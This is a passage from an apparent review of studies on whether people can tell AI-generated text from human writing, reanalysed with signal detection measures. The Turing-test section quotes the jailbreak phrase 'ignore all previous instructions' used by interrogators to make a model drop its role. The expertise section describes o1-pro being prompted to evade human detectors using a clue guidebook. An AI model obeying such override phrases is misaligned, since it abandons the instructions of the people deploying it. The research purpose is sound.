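The sample is also very small. If each of the 21 women counts as one judgment, as in Ramos's method, the 95% intervals run from about 65% to 95% with a warning and from about 32% to 71% without one, and they overlap slightly. In the teamwork study, people who expected no AI leaned strongly towards "human", so a shift in criterion is the more natural guess for at least part of the difference.

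### What questioning a partner adds

A reader who is warned that a text may be AI-generated can only read more carefully or lower the criterion, because the text stays the same. Someone warned that a chat partner may be an AI can also ask questions that nobody would ask a presumed human. The conversation then contains more evidence, and that alone can raise d'. Kober's participants may have asked such questions, but the unsuspecting members of the teamwork groups had no reason to.

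One way to measure the value of questioning is to show the transcript to people who did not ask the questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) asked people and language models to judge partners from transcripts of Turing tests. Both groups judged GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people, so d' was negative. Interrogators who asked their own questions in the one-partner tests had a d' of 0.3 to 0.4 for GPT-4. The comparison between separate experiments is rough, but it suggests that taking part helps a little. A later reader has to infer what the interrogator meant each question to reveal.

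Giving interrogators more time seems to help them only a little, if at all. In the 15-minute games, people exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute ones, and Llama and GPT-5 still passed. Jones and Bergen take this as evidence that the earlier results did not depend on time pressure. The extra time may still have helped somewhat. Among Prolific participants, Llama's win rate with the persona was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither difference is statistically reliable by itself, but both are in the direction expected if more time helps. Even so, interrogators' d' for Llama rose only from about −0.5 in the short games to about −0.2 in the long ones.

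Most interrogators did not gather strong evidence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because LLMs learn from vast amounts of writing about topics such as love and the weather. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its role.

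Shared background may also help judges identify the human. The undergraduates, whose human partners were fellow students, could ask about campus life and current slang. They picked Llama with its persona as the human in 45% of games, compared with 65% for the Prolific participants. But the students did better with nearly every kind of question, so their advantage may have had little to do with campus knowledge. They also still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games.

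A conversation also contains evidence in how each side responds to the other. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ChatbotID* that most software for detecting AI text overlooks this evidence because it was designed for whole documents. Human interrogators noticed some of it, and they were right more often when their stated reason was how directly a partner had handled questions, or a partner's ignorance of something an AI should know, than when they gave other reasons.

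A live LLM can also respond to questioning, which is its main difference from a finished text. GPT-4.5 could answer each probe in character, and its persona instructions covered what interrogators would look for. Jailbreaks exploit a weakness that developers are trying to remove, so their success in these games may not last. It is also unclear how much the tactics themselves helped, because interrogators chose them freely and the few who tried a jailbreak may have been more skilled to begin with. An experiment that assigned questioning tactics at random could measure how much each one adds to d'.

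## Ratings of naturalness, quality and confidence

Some researchers ask raters how natural, human-like or good a text is, instead of asking them to label it as human-written or AI-generated. Not all of these questions concern who wrote the text, since a reader can find a poem beautiful and still be sure that a chatbot wrote it.

### From a naturalness scale to an AUC

Suppose a rater scores 100 AI texts and 100 human texts for naturalness, from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (very natural). If unnatural writing is evidence of AI, the strictest criterion is to classify a text as AI only if the rater gave it a 1.

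| Naturalness | AI texts | Human texts | Hit rate if this rating or lower counts as "AI" | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are the points of the ROC curve. The AUC is 0.64, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.51.

Most papers compare mean ratings instead. Here the means are 2.85 for AI texts and 3.45 for human ones, a gap of 0.60. A second rater with the same impressions might avoid the ends of the scale, giving 2 instead of 1 and 4 instead of 5. This would shrink the gap to 0.40 but lower the AUC only to 0.63. Judged by the gap, the second rater would look a third less sensitive, although the two raters differ only in how they use the scale.

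Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the ratings gives Cohen's d, a common measure of the size of a difference. For one rater, it is close to d' (0.52 for the rater in the table). But when a researcher pools ratings from many people, differences between generous and harsh raters increase the standard deviation and lower Cohen's d. If raters' average ratings varied as much as one rater's scores do, Cohen's d would fall from 0.52 to about 0.37, with no change in anyone's ability to tell the texts apart. Calculating the AUC separately for each rater avoids this problem.

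Lancaster University's *Text editions* describes a test that collects a "human" or "AI" answer and a separate confidence rating. To analyze these responses as in the table, a researcher can first combine them into one scale that runs from "AI, very sure" to "human, very sure". Average confidence alone can't measure sensitivity, since people who perform at chance may still feel certain, as Chein and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

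A judgment paired with a confidence rating is harder to interpret when the judgment itself is graded. Participants in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* rated texts on a seven-point scale from "extremely AI-like" to "extremely human-like", then rated their confidence in that judgment. A participant could therefore be extremely confident that a text was only somewhat AI-like.

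### News items on a slider

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news items from 1,054 participants. Participants rated each item on two sliders, one running from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Separate sliders are better than a single real-or-fake question because an LLM can write a true story and a person can invent a false one. The AI items came from six models, including GPT-4o and some small open models.

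Ratings on the first slider differed very little between AI and human news, and the difference was not statistically significant (Cohen's d = 0.04, p = 0.38). This effect size is not a d', but it would correspond to an AUC of 0.51 if the two sets of ratings formed bell curves of equal width. Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell AI news from human news.

Their data are too limited to support such a firm answer. About 98% of the items were AI-generated, so if participants saw the items in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human texts. The published test statistic (t = 0.87) matches a Cohen's d of 0.04 only if the judgments were split about evenly between the sources. With 2% human texts, it implies a Cohen's d of about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.42. That interval includes both no discrimination and about as much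 as Chein and colleagues found.

Loth and colleagues also sorted participants into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. In signal detection terms, these groups differ in their criterion, and pooling them shrinks Cohen's d in the way described above. The researchers also treat the middle of the slider as chance level and note that all six models' average scores were close to it. The middle of the slider does not correspond to chance, however, because discrimination would be perfect if every AI text scored 50 and every human text scored 80.

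The finding on domain knowledge has a similar weakness. "Domain expertise" means how familiar participants said they were with fake news, and it correlated with accuracy in judging the source (r = 0.35). When nearly every item is AI-generated, accuracy is almost equal to the hit rate, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" will do well. Participants who reported more familiarity with fake news may just have been more suspicious. Ruling this out would require each participant's false alarm rate, and 46 judgments are too few to estimate those rates.

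Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly defaulted to "fake". Loth and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue. But a growing preference for one answer is a shift in criterion, and sensitivity may not have fallen. The evidence for the decline also comes from a minority of participants, since three quarters judged 22 items or fewer.

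The published counts are also inconsistent. Each participant supposedly judged at least five items, so 1,054 people would have produced at least 5,270 judgments, but only 2,318 are reported. The correlation between accuracy and political views (r = −0.10, p = 0.12) suggests a sample of about 240. If 240 people made the 2,318 judgments, they averaged about ten each, which is much closer to the stated median of 12. The reported number of participants may therefore be wrong.

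### What a negative d' means

Sometimes raters find AI texts more human-like than human texts. The AUC is then below 0.5 and d' is negative. Response bias cannot normally cause this, because it moves the hit rate and the false alarm rate in the same direction.

The cause must be in the evidence. Suppose a reader's impression is a weighted sum of independent cues, each measured in standard deviations. Let w be the weight that the reader gives a cue as a sign of AI, and δ the amount by which AI texts exceed human texts on that cue. Then

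d' = Σwδ / √(Σw²)

Suppose the AI texts are less obscure than the human ones (δ = −0.8) and more repetitive (δ = +0.5). For a reader who takes obscurity as a strong sign of AI (w = 1) and repetition as a weaker one (w = 0.5), the weighted sum is −0.80 + 0.25 = −0.55, which divided by 1.12 gives a d' of −0.49. A reader who weighted both cues correctly would reach +0.94 on the same texts. The first reader notices a real difference but draws the wrong conclusion from it, as did the interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for the human.

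The one exception arises when the two curves have different widths. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for human texts, and a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for AI texts. A very strict rater with a criterion at 1.5 would label 0.8% of the AI texts and 6.7% of the human texts "AI". The usual formula gives a d' of −0.90, although the AUC is 0.61.

Graded answers help to distinguish this from a true reversal, which should appear at both lax and strict cutoffs. The negative d' in the data of Cheng and colleagues appeared at both cutoffs, which is consistent with a true reversal. Leaving out the "mixed" answers also gives a negative d' (−1.33), because the raters called 3 of 13 AI texts and 13 of 18 human texts "AI".

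### Poems

Porter and Machery (2024) found a small reversal with poetry. They took five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT 3.5 write five more in each poet's style. They used the first five poems it produced for each poet, without picking the best.

Participants were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, which corresponds to a d' of −0.17 assuming unbiased raters and a balanced set. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.21 to −0.13, but the study had only 100 poems, so the uncertainty about poems in general is larger. The effect is about half the size of the one that Jakesch and colleagues produced by selecting the most human-looking AI profiles.

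In a second experiment, other participants rated the AI poems higher than the human ones on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, although telling people that a poem was AI-generated lowered its rating. Porter and Machery suggest that non-expert readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a participant who complained that T. S. Eliot's lines made no sense and did not come from someone with feelings.

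This explanation fits the cue model well. If readers expect people to write better poems than machines, they will attribute the poems they enjoy to people. If they also enjoy the AI poems more, d' will fall below zero.

### Short stories

In *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg more fully separated liking a text from beliefs about who wrote it. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each participant, not always truthfully, either that a human had written the story or that an AI had. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

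According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026), participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human-written ones. Believing that a human had written an AI story added a further 3%. If this belief had the same effect on both kinds of story, the quality ratings would be as follows, with the lowest set to 100.

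| True author | Participants told "AI" | Participants told "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT | 106 | 109 |

Comparing ratings down a column shows which stories people preferred. Because the researchers assigned the labels, comparing ratings across a row shows that beliefs about the author change them. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that this prejudice against AI writing is hard to reduce. The table does not measure detection, since the ratings involve no guess about the author.

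Sears and Weisberg ran two more experiments in which 905 other people read AI-generated and human-written stories and guessed who had written each. They report that participants did no better than chance. Il Foglio gives the scores as 39% in one test and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) gives only the lower score, as "four in 10".

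If participants had to pick the AI story from a pair, chance would be 50%, and the scores of 39% and 52% would correspond to a d' of −0.40 and 0.07. With several hundred people in each test, 39% would clearly show that participants tended to mistake the AI story for the human one. But chance could be lower under another answer format, for instance if participants labelled each story separately and had to get both right, so the 39% is weak evidence for a negative d' in fiction. The 52% is harder to reconcile with a general rule that readers credit people with the stories they like, because such a rule should have pushed that score below 50% too if these readers also preferred the AI's stories.

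The preference may not extend far beyond these stories. There were only three by each kind of author, so one dull human story could account for much of the 6% difference. Appel, Malecki and colleagues used 100 stories by students and 100 that ChatGPT wrote from the same prompts. They gave each reader one story at random, so a single dull story would have little influence on the average ratings.

### Moral judgments rewritten to look human

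Participants in a study by Garcia and colleagues were 64% to 71% accurate at telling whether a moral judgment came from a human or an AI. They also said whether they agreed with each answer. For everyday questions with no moral stakes, they agreed more with the human answers. In "personal" dilemmas, such as the one about pushing someone off a bridge, they agreed more with the AI answers, though this preference was statistically significant only for davinci-003, the newer of the two models.

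Participants also agreed more with answers they believed were written by humans, regardless of who had written them. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias, but their participants guessed who wrote each answer, whereas Sears and Weisberg assigned that belief. People may have agreed less with an answer because they thought an AI had written it, or they may have disagreed with it first and then concluded that an AI had written it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

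The results for davinci-003 show that people can prefer an AI's answers and still distinguish them from human ones. Participants identified authors more accurately in moral scenarios than in non-moral ones, and they preferred the AI's answers in the personal dilemmas. A researcher who treated agreement as a sign that an answer seemed human would have concluded that d' was negative in those dilemmas, even though participants were fairly good at identifying the author.

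Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the davinci-002 answers to look more human, by shortening them, adding typing errors and imitating human examples. With 77 new participants, accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. For unbiased raters, this means d' fell from about 0.7 to below 0.5. Participants still took typing errors as a sign of a human author, though the errors were now equally common in both sets of answers. A cue that is equally common in both sets adds noise to raters' impressions but no information, so it lowers d' towards zero but can't make it negative. First-person pronouns, which the rewriting had not targeted, also continued to influence participants' guesses.

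In the personal dilemmas, participants also no longer preferred the AI's answers after rewriting, though the belief effect remained. Rewriting an answer can thus change both how much people like it and how easily they recognise its author, so a fall in one measure can't simply be taken as evidence of a fall in the other.

### When naturalness can stand in for detection

Judges who can tell AI texts from human ones sometimes also rate the AI texts lower. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three surgeons graded review texts on the German school scale, where 1 is the best mark. Human texts averaged 1.87 and AI texts 2.64. The surgeons correctly identified 92% of the human texts and 73% of the AI texts, a d' of 2.02. Their grades alone would have separated the two groups fairly well, because most of the AI texts were worse. The exception was the GPT-4 text,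 which all three surgeons took for human.

Siddique's (2023) Adelaide thesis on psychology abstracts found the opposite pattern. Participants rated ChatGPT's abstracts as better written than the human ones, while their direct guesses about authorship gave a d' of only 0.11. Using the quality ratings as a substitute for human-likeness would have given a negative d' for the same readers.

Raters may take "natural" to mean "good" or "human". A text full of careless mistakes can seem unnatural as prose but obviously human. The safest approach is to ask some of the raters both how natural each text is and whether a human or an AI wrote it, then calculate how well each rater's naturalness scores predict that rater's own "AI" and "human" answers. An AUC near 1 would justify replacing the detection question with naturalness ratings for similar texts and raters, while one near 0.5 would mean that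 the scores reflect something else, most likely taste. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence collected suitable data in an informal online quiz, described in PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite*, where readers rated eight very short stories and guessed who had written them.

Raters must also have the possibility of AI in mind. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants compared the quality of moral arguments before learning that a computer had written some of them. When the researchers then asked who had written the arguments, only seven participants (2.5%) suggested an AI. This lack of suspicion makes the ratings better evidence of what people like, but the ratings can't show whether the same people would have recognised the AI's arguments if asked to look for them.

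Equal ratings also do not prove that AI text is undetectable. In the original answers that Garcia and colleagues collected, surface cues such as typing errors influenced readers' guesses about the author but had no detectable effect on their agreement with the answers. Two texts can therefore be equally persuasive even if readers can tell whether a person or an AI wrote one of them.

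## Rater expertise and training

The urologists and psychiatrists described earlier were little better than ordinary readers at spotting AI text, so professional standing alone doesn't make someone a good rater. Expertise can mean several things. A neurologist knows the subject of an essay on nerve fibres, an editor is practised at judging prose on any subject, and someone who corrects chatbot drafts every day knows how LLMs write. Few studies separate these kinds of knowledge, and many raters have more than one.

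### Nine freelancers

The best evidence that some people can reliably recognise AI prose comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. Each batch held 60 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and an LLM wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Raters saw one article at a time, without its title. They labelled it as human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph of explanation. Nobody told them which articles they had got wrong.

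GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four raters did not use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones "AI", which gives a d' of about 0.13. The other five often used LLMs for writing. They labelled 92.7% of the AI articles and 4.0% of the human ones "AI", for a d' of about 3.2. Both d' values come from averaged rates, so they may differ somewhat from the typical rater's d'. The paper's text gives false alarm rates of 52.5% and 3.3%, slightly different from those in its table, but each discrepancy amounts to one article and changes d' by less than 0.1.

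The researchers called the five frequent users experts and gave them four more batches. One had articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another had GPT-4o articles that the model had paraphrased sentence by sentence. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-pro wrote the AI articles for the last two. For the final, "humanised" batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would evade detection by a reader who followed it.

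The table shows each expert's hit rate and false alarm rate, in percent. The last two columns are computed from all 300 articles with the log-linear correction.

| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 / 3 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 7 | 90 / 23 | 3.27 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 97 / 0 | 80 / 30 | 87 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 87 / 10 | 2.32 | 0.00 |
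| 3 | 87 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 17 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 2.23 | +0.88 |
| 4 | 90 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 3.41 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 3.61 | +0.33 |

Expert 3 caught nearly every AI article in the second and third batches, then 16.7% of the o1-pro articles and none of the humanised ones. This drop came from a change in the AI articles rather than growing caution, since Expert 3's false alarm rate was close to zero throughout. Expert 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The AI curve therefore moved towards the human one, and c became large and positive because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which also moved.

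Expert 1's false alarms in the last batch look more like a real shift in criterion. Expert 1 labelled seven human-written articles as AI-generated in that batch, compared with three in the first four batches combined, although the human articles came from the same publications as before. Expert 2, who did worst with Claude's text, relied more than the other raters on words that AI overuses and had no experience with the ones Claude uses most.

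The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They looked for words such as "crucial" and "testament", lists of exactly three items, cheerful closing summaries, and quotations that all sounded alike. The non-experts also looked at vocabulary but suspected any fancy word. They took run-on sentences and a neutral tone as signs of AI, although run-on sentences are more common in human writing and a neutral tone is normal in journalism. The experts' cues could mislead them too. Half of their explanations for false alarms mentioned sentence structure, because some journalists also use lists of three.

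### Why the majority vote did better

The five experts' majority labels for the articles gave 149 hits out of 150 and no false alarms. The corrected d' is about 5.0, close to the maximum of 5.4 possible with this many articles.

A majority vote is wrong only if at least three of the five raters misjudge the same article. If each is right 93% of the time and their mistakes are independent, that happens about once in 300 articles. The experts' actual rates varied by batch, and Expert 3 contributed almost nothing in the last two. At those rates, if mistakes were independent, the vote would miss about 1.2 AI articles in total, and it missed one. The experts' errors therefore seem to have been close to independent.

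The experts' explanations suggest that they looked for different clues, so an article that avoided one expert's clues would usually contain another's. Only Expert 1 noticed that LLMs often name people Emily or Sarah; one of those names appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Expert 4 paid more attention to the flow of an article, and Expert 5 to whether quotations sounded natural. The three experts who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure misjudged the one AI article that the vote missed.

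Voting helps weak raters much less. Five independent raters with the non-experts' average rates would reach a hit rate of 62% and a false alarm rate of 53% by majority vote, raising d' only from 0.13 to 0.24. Voting lowers accuracy when a shared misconception makes raters wrong more often than right. Five people who are each right 40% of the time would be right only 32% of the time by majority vote, even if their errors were otherwise independent. A panel of ordinary readers judging the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues selected to look human would have this problem.

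### How far the result extends

The study had only five experts, and the researchers selected them for being good at the task. Of the five people hired first, only one did well. The researchers then recruited ten more freelancers with a similar background. All ten used LLMs often, had edited LLM output and worked in writing or editing. They first judged five articles that had fooled at least three of the original raters. Five of the ten got four or more right and went on to the rest of the first batch, where four reached the required 90%. Those four and the original top performer became the "experts".

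The first batch was used to select the experts and also counted toward the published result, which inflates the d' of 3.2. Expert 3 passed with 54 correct answers out of 60, the minimum. The four later batches give a fairer estimate because the researchers had already chosen the experts. Across those batches, the average hit rate was 85.5% and the average false alarm rate was 6.2%, for a d' of about 2.6. That is still far higher than ordinary readers have achieved with plain text, so the selected experts had a real and fairly lasting skill.

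The paper's title implies that frequent users in general have this skill, which the result does not show. Six of the ten recruits with the right background failed to qualify. As a group, the ten were probably better than chance, because half of them passed the five-article trial, which someone guessing would pass only 19% of the time. But some may have been only moderately good.

Detecting AI-generated text well may require both professional experience with language and regular use of LLMs. All five experts had both, using LLMs at least weekly. Of the four non-experts, three wrote, edited or taught English for a living, and the fourth used LLMs daily but worked in finance and operations. For these four, neither experience with prose nor daily use of LLMs was enough. This is only a hypothesis, because there were just nine raters and most were chosen for their scores or their background.

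### Teachers, doctors and literary scholars

Teachers know how students write, which should help them notice an essay no student would produce. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, first tested this with 89 trainee teachers in Germany. Each trainee judged four English essays about whether a teacher's rapport with students matters more than subject knowledge. Secondary school pupils learning English wrote two of the essays and ChatGPT wrote the other two, with one weak and one strong essay in each pair. The trainees knew that half the essays were AI-generated.

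Their hit rate was 45.1% and their false alarm rate 46.3%, for a d' of −0.03. They did worst with the deliberately weak ChatGPT essay, plausibly because they didn't expect a machine to write badly. Only 40% labelled it "AI", compared with 50% for the strong one. But each category contained only one essay, so peculiarities of those four texts could explain any of these figures.

A second experiment tested 200 experienced teachers. Fleckenstein and colleagues conclude that the teachers could not identify the ChatGPT texts either, although the more experienced ones showed some signs of being more accurate. According to a summary in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), the experienced teachers were slightly better than the trainees at classifying good essays but could not classify the weak ones correctly.

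Teachers look more capable when they compare two essays. Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023), in *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays*, gave 69 American high school teachers and 140 students six pairs of essays each. In each pair, ChatGPT had written one essay and a student had written the other by hand under supervision. The researchers had corrected the student essays' spelling and punctuation. Teachers identified the ChatGPT essay 70% of the time and students 62%. In a forced choice, these scores correspond to a d' of 0.74 and 0.43.

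The teachers' advantage didn't come from knowing the subject, since English teachers did no better than teachers of subjects such as maths and science. It may reflect their experience of student writing, though teachers also differ from students in age and perhaps in how seriously they took the task. Teachers and students alike were more likely to be wrong when the student's essay was good. In UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, Heyman warns that teachers may "accuse" good writers in particular, since many said they had guessed that the better essay was ChatGPT's. The effect was small, though. Student essays in correctly judged pairs had received an average grade of 85.5 from other teachers, compared with 86.7 for those in misjudged pairs.

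Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, came closest to comparing subject knowledge with skill in analysing texts. They gave 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars two pairs of long German essays each, with one essay in each pair by a medical student and the other by ChatGPT 3.5. The participants had up to a week to decide.

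| Raters | Correct choices | Percent correct | d' (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 31 of 43 | 72% | 0.83 |
| Humanities scholars | 17 of 26 | 65% | 0.56 |
| All | 48 of 69 | 70% | 0.72 |

The difference between the groups could easily be chance, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.5 to 3.9, which is compatible with a sizeable advantage for either group. Familiarity with the topic made no detectable difference, with 68% correct on the more familiar topics and 72% on the less familiar ones. Content errors, which specialists should be best placed to notice, accounted for only three of the 187 reasons given. Participants mostly mentioned repetition, wording and the coherence of the argument. Doru and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Waltzer in which 140 college instructors again scored 70%.

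An unbiased rater who scores 70% on pairs of texts would score about 64% on single texts. Part of the apparent gap between these studies and the one by Fleckenstein and colleagues therefore comes from the difference in task, and the rest may come from the essays.

Some subject specialists have done better. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), summarised by Fleckenstein and colleagues, reviewers correctly identified 68% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts as AI-generated and mistook 14% of the original abstracts for AI-generated ones, which gives a d' of 1.55. Measuring how much their scientific knowledge helped would require non-specialists to judge the same abstracts.

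### Researchers who work on language models

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) looked for the upper limit of human ability to detect AI-generated text in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* Their 19 raters were students and researchers in natural language processing, the field that produces LLMs. All were native speakers of the language they judged and had experience with LLM text. They judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages and averaged 87.6% correct. In a forced choice between two texts, this corresponds to a d' of 1.63.

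The raters mostly judged texts in pairs, and several saw labelled examples beforehand. Many of the results come from a single rater, which makes it hard to separate individual skill from the difficulty of the texts. Five raters identified Chinese question-and-answer texts almost perfectly, while a Vietnamese rater scored 80% on news and 51% on Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that LLMs imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it. In other cases, raters noticed that human texts contained more specific names, dates and numbers, and showed more awareness of local culture.

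The lowest score, an accuracy of 50.1%, came from a student who judged 900 Arabic tweets one at a time. Because two thirds of the tweets were AI-generated, this score is not clear evidence of guessing. The published rates for four dialects allow a better analysis.

| Dialect | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' (computed) | c (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 56% | 48% | 0.20 | −0.05 |
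| Moroccan | 51% | 46% | 0.12 | +0.04 |
| Levantine | 36% | 31% | 0.15 | +0.43 |
| Gulf | 29% | 19% | 0.33 | +0.73 |

The student correctly identified 52% of the human tweets in Egyptian dialect and 81% in Gulf dialect, but the difference mostly reflects a growing reluctance to answer "AI". Averaged over dialects, d' is about 0.2, barely distinguishable from zero. The student's expertise with LLMs helped little on texts this short.

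### Does using chatbots help?

Surveys that ask people how often they use LLMs mostly find no clear link between use and the ability to detect AI-generated text. Waltzer and colleagues found none, but they tested people in early 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Doru's participants scored 74% if they had used ChatGPT and 67% if they hadn't, but the difference was not reliable. Frequency of use did not predict detection in the Czech experiment described below. Zhao and colleagues found that frequency of use affected neither d' nor the criterion with GPT-4's answers, although frequent users were better at spotting GPT-5's.

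These null results are only weak evidence that experience with LLMs doesn't improve accuracy. Each of Waltzer's participants judged only six pairs, so someone with a true accuracy of 70% would often score 50% or 83%. With this much noise, only a strong relationship would be likely to show up. The survey questions also don't distinguish people who ask a chatbot for recipes from people who revise its prose line by line. If close reading of LLM text improves accuracy, a question about how often people use chatbots will measure that experience poorly.

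Another problem with self-reported knowledge is that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may simply be more suspicious, as the news study by Loth and colleagues showed.

### A model analysis with images

Training can raise percent correct by improving discrimination or by shifting a badly placed criterion. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) used signal detection theory to separate these two effects in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. They studied images, but their method would work just as well for text.

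Thirty-two US government analysts each judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, took a 30-minute lesson, and then judged 40 more. The lesson covered signs of AI such as malformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. It showed 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which risked making the analysts suspicious of real images too.

The analysts' d' rose by 0.36 (approximate 95% CI 0.1 to 0.6, p = 0.003), so they had become better at telling the images apart. Their c fell by 0.12 (approximate 95% CI −0.3 to +0.1, p = 0.23), so they may also have become slightly more inclined to answer "AI", but the data do not establish this.

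Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mostly because analysts mistook fewer real images for fakes. That conclusion rests on a mistake in the regression. Half the analysts saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half saw them in reverse. The researchers treated the difference between the two groups' improvements as the effect of training. But training should improve both groups, so its effect cancels out of that difference, which reflects how much easier one set was than the other. Averaging the two improvements would give the effect of training.

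The published coefficients are enough to calculate that average.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 77.5% | 85.5% |
| False alarm rate | 36% | 33% |
| d' | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| c | −0.20 | −0.31 |

Accuracy rose by about 5.5 points, and most of the gain came from AI images. The signal detection analysis averaged over the two groups, so the mistake does not affect it, and its published changes in d' and c closely match the table.

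The design still cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of practice, because every analyst received the lesson at the halfway point and there was no untrained group for comparison. Practice without feedback probably contributed little, since Kalashnikova and colleagues found that it produced a negligible gain with text.

Kamali and colleagues describe earlier training on artificial faces that raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on fake faces but lowered it by 5 points on real ones. This pattern suggests that the training increased people's sensitivity and also shifted their criterion toward answering "fake".

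### Immediate feedback on Czech texts

The clearest evidence that people can learn to recognise AI prose comes from Milička and colleagues. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages from many genres, each passage about 100 words long, and asked them to pick the human-written one in each pair. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by the text's author and the other by GPT-4o. Half the participants learned after each choice whether they were right, and the others learned their results only at the end.

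Participants without feedback were right 55.4% of the time (d' = 0.19), and those with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (d' = 0.55). Greater suspicion of AI can't explain the gain, because the task was a forced choice between two passages. Feedback might have corrected a habit of favouring the left or right passage, but the habit would have to have been strong to account for a gain of this size.

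The averages include the early trials, before participants had learned much. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial. Taken at face value, that implies accuracy rose from roughly 55% at the start to 74% at the end, when d' would be about 0.9. The group without feedback did not improve.

Much of the learning consisted of dropping false beliefs. Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable passage was human. They also expected AI to write in a static, formal style. Feedback weakened both assumptions. Several participants without feedback were consistently wrong, which suggests a negative d', but nobody in the feedback group was. Part of the average gain therefore came from people who already perceived a difference between the passages and learned which kind was AI-written.

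What participants learned may not transfer to other models. All the AI passages came from one version of GPT-4o with the same instructions, and the published example, about mushrooms, repeats "I love" in sentence after sentence. Participants could have learned patterns specific to these passages. Retesting them a month later with passages from another model would show how much of the skill lasts and transfers.

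### Examples, games and reading strategies

Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues (2021), who trained raters with written advice, annotated examples or labelled pairs of texts. All three seemed to help, but only the annotated examples had a statistically significant effect. This fits the Czech result, since feedback also gives raters labelled examples.

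Dugan and colleagues turned detection into a game and tested it with university students. Each text began with human-written sentences and could switch to LLM-written ones partway through, and players had to find the switch. Wang and colleagues give the success rate as 23.4%, which is hard to compare with other studies because the switch could come at many places in a text. Players varied widely in skill and could improve over time with suitable incentives.

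Such an improvement could reflect a change of criterion rather than greater sensitivity. A player who calls out at the first odd phrase will often be too early, and can do better just by waiting for more evidence. To measure sensitivity, a researcher could treat each sentence a player reads before calling out as a separate judgment. Calling out at a human sentence would then be a false alarm, and the hit rate would come from the sentences after the switch to AI-generated text.

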